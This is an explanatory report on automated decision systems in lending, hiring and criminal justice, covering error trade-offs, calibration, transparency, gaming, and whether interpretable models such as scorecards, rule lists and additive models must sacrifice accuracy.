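# Transparency and safety requirements for automated decisions in credit, hiring and criminal justice

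## What are automated decision systems, and how do they reach a decision?

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a person into a score, ranking, recommendation or decision about them. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to decide which applications a recruiter reads, and courts to help decide whom to release before trial. Some only apply rules that a person wrote, but the law firm ZwillGen warns in *Where AI & Privacy Intersect* (2026) that the law may cover those too. Most of the controversy concerns systems that learn their rule from records of past cases. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, include in this group anything from a regression on a few numbers to a large language model.

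### Developer, deployer and subject

The developer builds or sells the system, the deployer uses it on people, and the subject is the person it scores. For example, the German credit bureau SCHUFA scores how likely people are to pay their debts. SCHUFA is the developer, a bank that consults the score is the deployer, and the would-be borrower is the subject. It can be unclear which firm made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score can itself count as a decision if it plays a determining role in whether the bank lends. ZwillGen still gave this as the European position in July 2026.

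Employers and their software suppliers are disputing the same question in the United States. Workday sells hiring software, including a feature that compares a CV with a job posting. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, June 2026) reported that the company must face claims that its software screened out applicants at other firms. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says each customer switches the features on and configures them. Its request to stop applicants from suing as a group was pending on November 12, when Bot Mutiny reported it.

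Workday's point has some merit, but it doesn't settle who should be responsible for the result. A developer can document a tool's purpose and test results. It usually can't know how much weight a customer's recruiters give the output, as ZwillGen notes, and the rejected applicant sees neither the tool nor the recruiter.

In criminal justice the best-known example is COMPAS, a program from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores a defendant's risk of offending again. People have disputed its secrecy and errors for years. Here the court is the deployer and the defendant is the subject. According to a 2019 count cited by Liu and colleagues, over 60% of the US population lived in places that use risk assessment tools for decisions about release before trial. The judge still chooses between release, release with conditions, bail and jail, using the score as one piece of information.

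### Learning a rule from past cases

Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 old loans. Each record lists facts known on the day of the application (the inputs) and whether the borrower later defaulted (the outcome). A learning procedure fits a formula that turns the inputs into a number as close as possible to the outcome. In one simple version, least squares, a default counts as 1 and a repaid loan as 0. The procedure computes the formula *r* that minimizes the sum of (*r*(*x*) − *y*)² over all the old loans, where *x* is a borrower's inputs and *y* is the outcome.

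The ideal formula would be a giant lookup table: find every past borrower with exactly the same inputs as the new applicant and report the share who defaulted. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), uses this picture and explains why nobody can build the table. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten inputs with ten possible values each already give ten billion rows, and nearly all of them would be empty. So the procedure assumes some simpler shape and fits that. A traditional choice in lending is a sum of points, as in this invented scorecard:

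points = 350 + 10 × years of credit history − 2 × percentage of card limit used + 40 if the applicant missed no payment in the past year

The lender approves anyone with at least 380 points. Take an applicant with six years of credit history who has used 80% of her card limit and missed no payment. She gets 350 + 60 − 160 + 40 = 290 points, and the lender refuses her. The 380 is the threshold, the score at which the decision changes. (High points mean low risk here. A risk score such as the one from COMPAS runs the other way.)

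Someone also has to choose which outcome the formula predicts, and they often choose one the institution already records. Hospitals have used the future cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient is because, as Liu and colleagues explain, billing routinely produces cost data. Court tools predict rearrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. If the arrests are biased, the model will be too, according to University of Toronto lecture slides from 2019. Records can also become outdated. A tool trained on data from before a bail reform, or before a court began helping defendants attend their hearings, may overestimate the risk of everyone it scores today.

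### When a language model does the scoring

Hiring increasingly departs from this recipe, but it is hard to say how far. SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 members of the profession in December 2025 and found that 27% had AI in recruiting (*The State of AI in HR 2026*). In a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers, 35% said their companies use AI to screen or rank applications, and 6% said it can advance or reject people with limited human review (Bramwell, 2026, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). That poll comes from Resume Genius, which sells help with CVs, so SHRM's lower figure is probably safer.

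An employer can screen CVs with a general-purpose language model, which has learned from text at large rather than from the employer's past hires. The employer supplies a job posting and a CV and asks for, say, a score from 0 to 100. That score is not based on any record of who later did well in the job. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four openly available models on 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs. They asked each model for a score and a yes-or-no answer, then looked for the cutoff score that best reproduced its yes answers. The cutoff was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so a CV with a score of 65 could pass or fail depending on which model the employer used. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the CV every time.

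When a model compares two CVs, their order can also affect which one it picks. All four models picked the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications plus one, two or three more relevant ones. When the candidates differed by one qualification, nine models chose the better candidate in 44% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and on which AI had written the CVs. When they differed by three, the range was 73% to 99%. Most of the failures were refusals to choose, which do less harm than choosing the wrong person. The models date from 2025 and earlier, and the larger and newer ones did better, so today's best would presumably score higher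 on the same pairs. But real CVs were harder to judge than artificial ones.

Other screening tools measure how closely the text of a CV resembles the job posting, and applicants can change that text. *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) found, in a simulation with real CVs, that one round of AI rewriting displaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Much of the new text had no support in the original CV. Even after that material was removed or replaced, more than a third of the original top five still lost their places, which suggests that the ranking depended a good deal on wording.

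### Two kinds of error

No threshold sorts everyone correctly. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender that uses the scorecard, 100 of them would default if they got the loan, and the lender refuses 200.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Refused | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The scorecard wrongly flagged as defaulters 140 of the 900 applicants who would have repaid, a false positive rate of about 16%. These applicants are called false positives because "positive" means the outcome the system looks for, which here is default. The 40 defaulters whom the lender approved are false negatives.

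The scorecard classifies 820 of 1,000 people correctly, while approving everybody would be correct for 900. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because it ignores how much each error costs the lender. Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses nine. Approving everyone then earns 900 − 900 = 0, while the scorecard earns 760 − 360 = 400. The lender breaks even on an applicant with a 10% risk of default, so it should refuse anyone above that. University of Toronto lecture notes show the same general result for jail decisions. Once someone has assigned a weight to each kind of error, a single cutoff on the true risk minimizes the total weighted error.

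Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the lender lowered the threshold to 350 points, it might refuse only 100 people, 40 of whom would have defaulted. The false positive rate would drop to 60 in 900, about 7%, but the lender would approve 60 defaulters instead of 40. Eighty more good applicants would get loans, and the lender's earnings would fall from 400 to 300. The data alone can't determine which threshold is right. A bank can at least use its accounts to work out how much each kind of error costs. A court has to decide how many people it is willing to jail needlessly to prevent one crime, and no learning procedure can supply that number. Sometimes capacity sets the threshold. A recruiter with time for ten interviews takes the top ten applicants, so whether someone gets an interview depends on who else applied.

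### Calibration and AUC

Calibration is one of two measures that describe the score itself, before anyone picks a threshold. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the outcome. A lender converts a points total into a risk by checking how often past borrowers with the same total defaulted. Calibration is a property of groups, and *Classification* warns against reading the score as the probability for one individual.

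AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The error table allows a rough calculation from the lender's decisions alone. In 51% of random pairs of one would-be defaulter and one good payer, the lender refuses the defaulter and approves the payer. In 6% it does the reverse, and in the other 43% it makes the same decision for both. Counting half of those ties as correct gives an AUC of about 0.72.

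A score can have good calibration and a poor AUC, or the reverse. If 100 of 1,000 applicants would default, a lender that gave every applicant a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5. Halving every risk from an excellent model would leave its AUC unchanged but make the risks far too low. A vendor that advertises only an AUC therefore hasn't shown whether about 30% of the applicants given a 30% risk actually default.

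### Proxies and missing outcomes

The scorecard has no entry for age, race or sex, but it does count years of credit history, which are limited by an applicant's age. An input that carries information about a protected trait is a proxy for it, and deleting the trait from the data leaves its proxies in place. *Classification* shows how inputs that are each only slightly connected with a trait can together predict it with high accuracy. A model that used the trait before it was deleted can then infer it from the remaining inputs and end up as essentially the same rule. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the effect amounts to unlawful discrimination.

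A real lender could never complete the error table, because it sees outcomes only for the applicants it approved. Of those 800 people, 760 repay and 40 default, a loss rate of 5%. The lender doesn't learn that 140 of the 200 people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate the 16% false positive rate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects hiring, since an employer doesn't find out how the people it rejected would have done, and the courts, since no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial.

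The next model then has the same gap, because it learns from the people the last one let through. Lenders try to fill the gap with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as imputing the missing outcomes, for instance by extrapolating from approved borrowers. But if a lender never approves anyone scoring below 380, it has no outcomes in that range to check the extrapolation against. It could approve a few low scorers at random and see whether they repay, though this would lead to some extra defaults. A court that did the same would have to randomly release some defendants it would otherwise detain, which could endanger the public.

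### High stakes, and two separate demands

A setting is high-stakes when a wrong decision deprives a person of something major that is hard to get back, such as a job, a home loan or months of freedom, and the person can't simply go elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also include an imbalance of power, in which a few institutions make decisions about very many people, who can only respond, appeal or contest them. A prejudiced loan officer harms the customers of one branch, but a flawed automated system can harm people at many organizations. Workday, for example, says more than 11,500 organizations use its software.

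Regulators require systems in such settings to be both transparent and safe, and a system can meet one requirement without meeting the other. The invented scorecard is transparent because anyone can work out why the applicant got 290 points. But its formula doesn't show that the lender turns away 140 good customers. Finding that out requires testing the scorecard on people whose outcomes are known. An auditor could run the same test on a program whose workings are hidden and count its errors exactly, but the refused applicant still wouldn't know why she was refused.

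California's rules on automated decisions, which begin to apply in 2027, contain both transparency and safety requirements. ZwillGen lists notices before use and a right to request information about the system, along with a separate duty to carry out risk assessments. An employer that qualifies for the state's hiring exception is exempt only from the duty to let people opt out. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, also calls for transparency and impact assessments. It adds due process for the people affected, since an applicant who knows the reason for a refusal still needs somewhere to take a complaint.

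## What does it mean for a learned decision rule to be transparent?

"Transparency" can mean at least five things: notice that a system is in use, disclosure of its code or data, a model that a person can follow, reasons for one decision, and access for an auditor. A bank can provide one of these and withhold the rest. In the invented scorecard example, the applicant refused with 290 points would learn something different from each.

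### Five things called transparency

Notice is the easiest form of transparency to give. If the bank tells applicants that software scores them, a refused applicant knows there is a score to ask about, and a regulator knows where to look. Notice doesn't tell either of them how the score works, but applicants have to know about a score before they can contest it.

Disclosure means publishing the program's source code, the data it learned from, or the model's weights (the numbers fitted by the learning procedure, such as the scorecard's 10 points per year of credit history). An expert working for a court can then rerun the system and look for mistakes. With a learned rule, the choice of what to publish matters a great deal. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that the code exposes only the learning method, because the rule itself comes from the data. A bank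 that published only its least-squares program would reveal a textbook procedure but none of the weights.

If people can follow a credit model, an applicant can check her own score, a loan officer can spot a mistyped figure, and a court can check whether race is among the inputs. But none of them can tell from the formula alone what the bank's error rates are or which inputs are proxies for race.

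Reasons for one decision help the applicant correct an error or dispute a refusal if they are specific enough. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggests that a useful explanation makes clear claims that could turn out to be false, and comes with some way of changing the decision if they do. "You have used 80% of your card limit" meets the first condition, unlike "your profile did not meet our criteria." In *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found that few regulations define a sufficient explanation. The reasons may come from a separate post-hoc method, which might not describe the model accurately. Even accurate reasons don't show how the bank treats other applicants.

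An auditor with access to the system can compare its errors between groups, but a refused applicant has to rely on the auditor's findings. Kroll and colleagues call testing that uses only inputs and outputs the least powerful way to check software. Testers who can also read the code know better where to look for faults.

### When can a person follow a model?

Researchers usually call a model that a person can follow "interpretable". Lipton argued that they had never agreed on what the word meant, and separated three properties:

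- **Simulatability:** a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the learning procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will settle on a single best answer.

Three examples of learned decision rules are the scorecard, an ensemble of 500 decision trees, and a language model that ranks CVs. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "has the applicant used more than 60% of her card limit?", that ends in an estimate of risk. The ensemble combines the estimates from all 500 trees. In this example, each tree applies eight questions to an applicant.

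| | Scorecard | 500-tree ensemble | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes, with a minute of arithmetic | No: 4,000 questions per applicant | No: billions of multiplications per word |
| Decomposability | Yes, though the weights can mislead | Partly: each question is readable, but the same input recurs in hundreds of trees | Mostly no: the CV is readable, but single weights have no plain meaning |
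| Algorithmic transparency | Yes: least squares has one best answer | Partly: the steps are simple, but random draws usually make each run different | No: nobody can guarantee in advance how well training will work |

At five seconds a question, a person would need five and a half hours to work through the ensemble for one applicant. Reading the whole model would take far longer, since a tree with eight questions on every path contains 255 in total, or 127,500 across the ensemble. Lipton separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction because an enormous model can still need little work to make one.

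Transparency depends on a model's size as well as its type. A scorecard with 2,000 inputs would fail the test of simulatability, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network might be easier to follow than a very large linear model. Weights can also be misleading, because they depend on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, vaccination can be associated with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The scorecard's 10 points per year of credit history might likewise shrink or vanish if the lender added another input, so an applicant shouldn't infer from them what makes people repay.

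Researchers still use these categories, but not always in the same sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by all three and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. But it defines algorithmic transparency as an open calculation from input to output, whereas Lipton applied the term to the learning procedure. A language model with published weights could arguably qualify under the newer definition. A vendor that advertises "algorithmic transparency" should therefore say which definition it is using.

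Loan officers have none of the three properties. They can give reasons, but, as Lipton notes, the way people reach decisions may differ from the way they explain them. Because a bank can inspect its software but not its employees' thought processes, it is reasonable to hold the software to a standard that no human decision-maker meets.

### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

A decision rule can be opaque for reasons other than the form of the model. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical literacy, and the complexity of machine learning at the scale where it becomes useful.

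The scorecard's arithmetic is easy, so the applicant could follow it unless the bank kept it secret. If the bank published the tree ensemble, a data analyst could read any one tree, though the applicant probably couldn't, and even the analyst couldn't keep the ensemble's 127,500 questions in mind. A language model that an employer rents from a developer is usually opaque in all three ways. Switching to an openly available model, like the four that Roy and colleagues tested on CVs, would remove most of the secrecy but not the need for expertise or the complexity. COMPAS, the court tool, seems to be closer to the scorecard. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites earlier work that treats COMPAS as a black box because it is proprietary, while its documentation suggests that it isn't too complex to follow.

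A law that requires a decision rule to be published helps only with secrecy. An applicant who lacks the training to understand the rule needs an expert to help her. If the model is too complex to understand, the remedy is a simpler model or some other evidence that the complex one works.

Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, and *Accountable Algorithms* had already argued that choosing a model nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. It seems right that complexity doesn't excuse a bank from answering for the ensemble it chose, but holding the bank responsible doesn't make the ensemble any easier for an applicant to understand.

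Doboszewski and Elder, who are philosophers of science, defend opaque methods with a different argument. They argue that astronomers can rely on a method they don't understand, provided that other methods independently check its results. Lenders meet this condition only in part, because they don't know whether refused applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem). Refused applicants are also the people most likely to want an explanation, and they want more than reliability, since a reliable scoring method can still use a wrong figure from one person's file.

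### Is publishing the code enough?

Kroll and colleagues argue that it isn't sufficient for the bank to publish all of its code, weights and data. The applicant still can't tell whether the bank used the published rule in her case or an employee made the decision on a whim. If the system updates itself often, the published version may be obsolete before anyone has analysed it. Randomness is a further problem, because an official running a visa lottery could rerun the program until a favoured person won, and the published code would look the same.

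They argue that publication isn't necessary either, because cryptography can prove things about a rule that stays secret. The property they most want to prove is procedural regularity, which means that the institution fixed one rule before it knew whom it would be judging and then applied that rule to everyone. For the lender, it could work like this:

1. Before taking applications, the lender computes a short string of characters from its secret scorecard and publishes the string. This is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the scorecard from the string, and the lender can't later produce a different scorecard that fits it.
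2. When the lender scores an applicant, it also gives her a zero-knowledge proof. Her own software can use this to check that the committed scorecard really turns her inputs into 290 points. She learns nothing else about the scorecard.
3. If she sues, the lender can give the court the scorecard and a key that opens the commitment. The court can then confirm that this is the scorecard the lender fixed at the start.

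Without the proof in the middle step, a dishonest lender could publish a meaningless string and later fail to open it. A court could punish the lender for that but might never learn which rule the lender had used.

The method lets an applicant check whether the bank singled her out, but not whether the rule itself is bad, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A lender could commit to a scorecard that deducts 100 points for living in a poor neighbourhood, apply it to everyone and pass every check. If the lender entered a wrong figure, the proof would confirm only that the scorecard had processed that figure correctly. The same tools can prove that a rule doesn't use race, but other inputs may still act as proxies for it.

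Later work has tried to prove more about the rule itself. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that lets the owner of a secret model prove that the model meets a measure of fairness. The proof took 343 seconds to generate for a model with 47 million parameters. The measure depends on the weights and some summary information about the inputs, not on any particular set of applicants, so someone still has to count the model's errors on real people. The tested model is also far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters.

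Government transparency efforts have also moved away from disclosing source code and data, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*. The essay says this is partly because open-government rules have provided neither information nor good governance where agencies use algorithms.

### Gaming, trade secrets and privacy

Institutions also have reasons to keep a rule secret, and the most serious is probably that applicants can game it. Suppose the refused applicant's 80% card use comes from owing $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit. After reading the scorecard, she takes out a second card with a $7,500 limit and doesn't use it. Her card use falls to 32% of her combined limit, so she loses 64 points instead of 160 and ends up with 386. The lender approves her, although her debt and income haven't changed. High card use predicted default among past borrowers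 because people who are short of money tend to run up their cards, but a higher limit doesn't make her any less short of money. If enough applicants do the same, card use stops predicting default and the lender's losses rise.

In 2016, Lipton described how borrowers can manipulate real credit scores by asking for higher limits while spending as before. FICO, which produces the best-known US credit scores, and the credit bureau Experian have both acknowledged that people can manipulate their ratings, and have suggested guides to improving them.

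Kroll and colleagues take seriously the risk that applicants will game a published rule, but their account also suggests a reply. Applicants have reason to game a rule when the benefit outweighs the effort or expense of changing an input, and gaming does the most damage when that input is only loosely connected with the outcome. Income is harder to change than a card limit and more closely tied to the ability to repay, so a lender worried about publication could rely more on inputs like income. Some changes in behaviour are also welcome. An applicant who learns that a missed payment lowers their score by 40 points, and starts paying on time, has probably become a better risk. Secrecy doesn't end gaming either, because people who can guess the rule or pay for advice can still do it. The case for secrecy is stronger in tax audits, where cheats who know the warning signs can avoid them.

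Trade secrets are a reason not to publish a lender's formula to everybody, because competitors could copy what the lender spent years refining. The lender can still give an applicant the reasons for a refusal, which reveals little of the formula, and an auditor can examine all of it under a duty of confidentiality. How much a court can order a company to reveal is a separate legal question.

The privacy objection applies mainly to the data. The lender's records describe other people's finances, and Kroll and colleagues note that statutes restrict the disclosure of some financial and medical data. Privacy is therefore a good reason not to publish the records, but not to withhold the scorecard, whose few weights don't identify anyone, or to refuse to explain an applicant's own case to her. The objection is stronger when a system explains a decision by pointing to similar past borrowers, who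 might be recognizable.

### Do people use a clear model better?

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They thought some systems could do without explanations, such as software that sorts mail by postal code, because errors matter little or long experience has shown that it works. Lending is harder, since nobody can list in advance every kind of unfairness that a test should look for. If people rely on explanations there, someone should check that the explanations help.

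Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three ways to test whether a model is interpretable. An application-grounded test uses real users and their real task. For example, loan officers might assess applications with and without an explanation while researchers count the errors they catch. Explanations written by people serve as a baseline. This kind of test gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. A human-grounded test gives lay people a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output or saying what would have to change to get a different one. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and measures a stand-in for clarity, such as how few inputs a model uses. It is only as good as the evidence from earlier experiments with people that the stand-in tracks understanding. The limit on tree depth in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is one such stand-in.

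In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered, human-grounded experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. Like the scorecard, the model was a simple sum. Its shorter version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

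The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and they saw either its formula or only its output. The fifth group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the presentation. These participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

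People who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-input model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average if they had accepted the model's prediction.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula's predicted price is about $1.5 million, which is too high because it doesn't account for how unusual it is to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. People who could see that the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates differed from the prediction by similar amounts.

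A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the clear formula disappeared. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the formula again corrected the model less than people with the black box when neither group saw the message, but there was no significant difference when both did.

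The researchers suspect that people overlook what is strange about the apartment because they are overloaded with numbers. The results for the eight-input formula, which put the most numbers on the screen, fit this explanation. In the first two experiments, it led to the worst guesses about the model and the worst price estimates, though the researchers did this analysis only after seeing the data.

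The participants were lay people earning between $1 and $2.50 for a task with no consequences, and the model was a linear formula for house prices. Loan officers who use the same scorecard every day might learn to look past the numbers, or they might stop paying attention to the applicant. Experience may not help. Ramachandram and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which lay people's trust in an explanation depended on how faithfully it represented the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched their existing beliefs.

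Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers have users make their own estimate first, warn them about unusual cases, and show the formula only on request. They don't recommend abandoning clear models, partly because the clear formula helped them find a weak point. They invented the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how heavily the model weighted bathrooms, which would have been harder to discover in a black box. An auditor with access to a lender's scorecard could search it for weak points in the same way.

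## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

An interpretable model usually loses little or no accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as a credit file or a criminal record. The loss can be much larger if the model must also be short enough to fit on an index card. The argument that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy is weakest when the input is free text, such as a CV.

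### What the trade-off claim says

Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models. If a lender could find the best model of every kind, the best interpretable one could therefore tie with the best overall, but it could never beat it. Write *L*(*f*) for the error rate of model *f* on new applicants. The cost of interpretability is then

cost = (lowest *L* among interpretable models) − (lowest *L* among all models) ≥ 0

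People who believe in a trade-off think an interpretable model nearly always loses enough accuracy to matter. This belief is still common. In a study of kidney allocation, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) write that "it is well-known that interpretability comes at a cost".

In practice, lenders don't find the best model of every kind, because they have a limited number of old loans to learn from. A very flexible model can fit chance patterns in those records that won't recur (this is called overfitting). A simple model can then do better on new applicants, even though in principle the best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model of any kind.

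The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known attack on the trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, or tables whose columns each have a natural meaning. She argued that once analysts have prepared such data properly, simple methods often perform about as well as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. She allowed that some high-stakes application might need a black box, but she hadn't come across one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and financial risk.

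Rudin also tried to explain why so many people believed otherwise. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had published a chart in which accuracy fell smoothly as models became easier to explain, but the axes had no numbers and the chart used no data. In her view, journals and conferences add to the problem because they often reject papers that report little or no improvement. This gives researchers a reason to pick datasets on which their new method does better, and to put less effort into tuning the simple method they compare it with.

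### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into an argument for simple models. They define the Rashomon set as every model whose error on the training data is within some tolerance θ of the best:

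Rashomon set = { *f* : error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + θ }

If a lender's best model misclassifies 18% of past borrowers and the tolerance is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every candidate model that misclassifies 19% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all candidate models that belong to this set.

Suppose a lender has 100,000 candidate models, 1% of them are accurate enough to be in the Rashomon set, and the simple models are scattered among the candidates at random. If 526 of the candidates are simple, the chance that none of those is in the Rashomon set is about 0.99^526, or half of one percent. If only 0.1% of the candidates were accurate enough, the lender would need about 5,156 simple models to make that chance as small. A large Rashomon set therefore makes it likely that at least one simple model is in it.

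Simple models aren't scattered at random, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. Their more realistic version needs two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model must cause only a small change in its error. If both hold, a large enough Rashomon set must contain simple models. Analysts can rarely check these conditions, and nobody can compute which models will do well on future applicants. So the argument gives a lender a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee it will find one.

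The lender can easily judge whether the search is worthwhile by running several standard methods on its data. If they all reach about the same accuracy without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large.

Noise in the data may also favour simple models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that an analyst who suspects some noise should expect simpler models to perform well. In its tests on 19 datasets, more complex types of model contained a smaller share of good models. The argument seems likely to apply to predictions of loan default and rearrest. Whether someone defaults can depend on a later illness or layoff that no credit file could contain, so many of the fine distinctions a complex model draws between borrowers may be due to chance.

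A lender can also search the Rashomon set for a model that discriminates less, which matters for the legal tests of discrimination.

### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

People have made **scorecards** by hand for about a century, but software can now choose the points. Rudin gives an example, built by a method called RiskSLIM, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison:

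| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^−(points − 1)), which gives 27% for zero points, 50% for one and 95% for four. To find the points, RiskSLIM tries to minimize

average prediction loss + λ × (number of facts used)

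where every fact gets a whole number of points between −10 and 10. The loss is larger when the model is confident and wrong. The number λ sets how much the prediction has to improve before another fact earns a place on the card. Whole numbers make the problem hard, because the software can't simply slide each weight towards its best value. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is easier but, according to Rudin, tends to give less accurate scorecards.

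A **rule list** is a chain of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the case. The CORELS method finds the list that minimizes the share of people misclassified plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, a rule has to remove at least one error per hundred people to stay in. CORELS doesn't check every possible list, which could take longer than the age of the universe. It uses mathematical results to rule out huge families of lists at once, and can still prove that the list it returns is the best one. On records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, this took less than a minute and produced the following model:

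1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, and treats women of the same age differently. A defence lawyer could see both problems without an expert's help, and would object to them.

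An **additive model** replaces points with curves. Its general form is

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default, *p*. Each *x* is an input, each *f* is a curve learned from the data, and *b* is a constant. The function *g* puts the probability on a scale where the inputs' contributions can be added. For loans this is usually the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

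The applicant from the earlier scorecard example has six years of credit history, 80% card use and no missed payments. If *b* is −2.2 and her three curves give −0.1, +1.2 and −0.4, the total is −1.5, which converts to an 18% risk of default. The original scorecard deducts two points for every percentage point of card use. A curve could instead stay flat up to 50% and then rise steeply, if past borrowers' default risk followed that pattern.

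An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern additive model developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns a curve for each input. The training procedure fits a small decision tree on one input to the errors that remain and adds the result to that input's curve. It repeats this for each input in turn, many times over. An EBM can also add terms for pairs of inputs, for example if high card use is a worse sign in someone with a short credit history. The final curves are averages from several models trained on different samples of the data. Amsterdam chose an EBM for its welfare-fraud model.

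An EBM with 40 inputs is much harder to follow than the four-line rule list. An analyst can plot and check every curve, but few people could keep them all in mind at once. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable but not easy to simulate. Rudin's definition of interpretability is broad and varies with the field, which makes it easier to find an accurate model that qualifies. Anyone claiming that interpretability does not reduce accuracy should therefore specify the type of model.

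### The evidence up to 2019

In an influential example from the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, a set of rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. Using the rule to send such patients home would have endangered them. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell what other misleading patterns it had learned.

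In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that included pairs of inputs. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The model also learned the asthma pattern, but this time doctors could see the term responsible and remove it.

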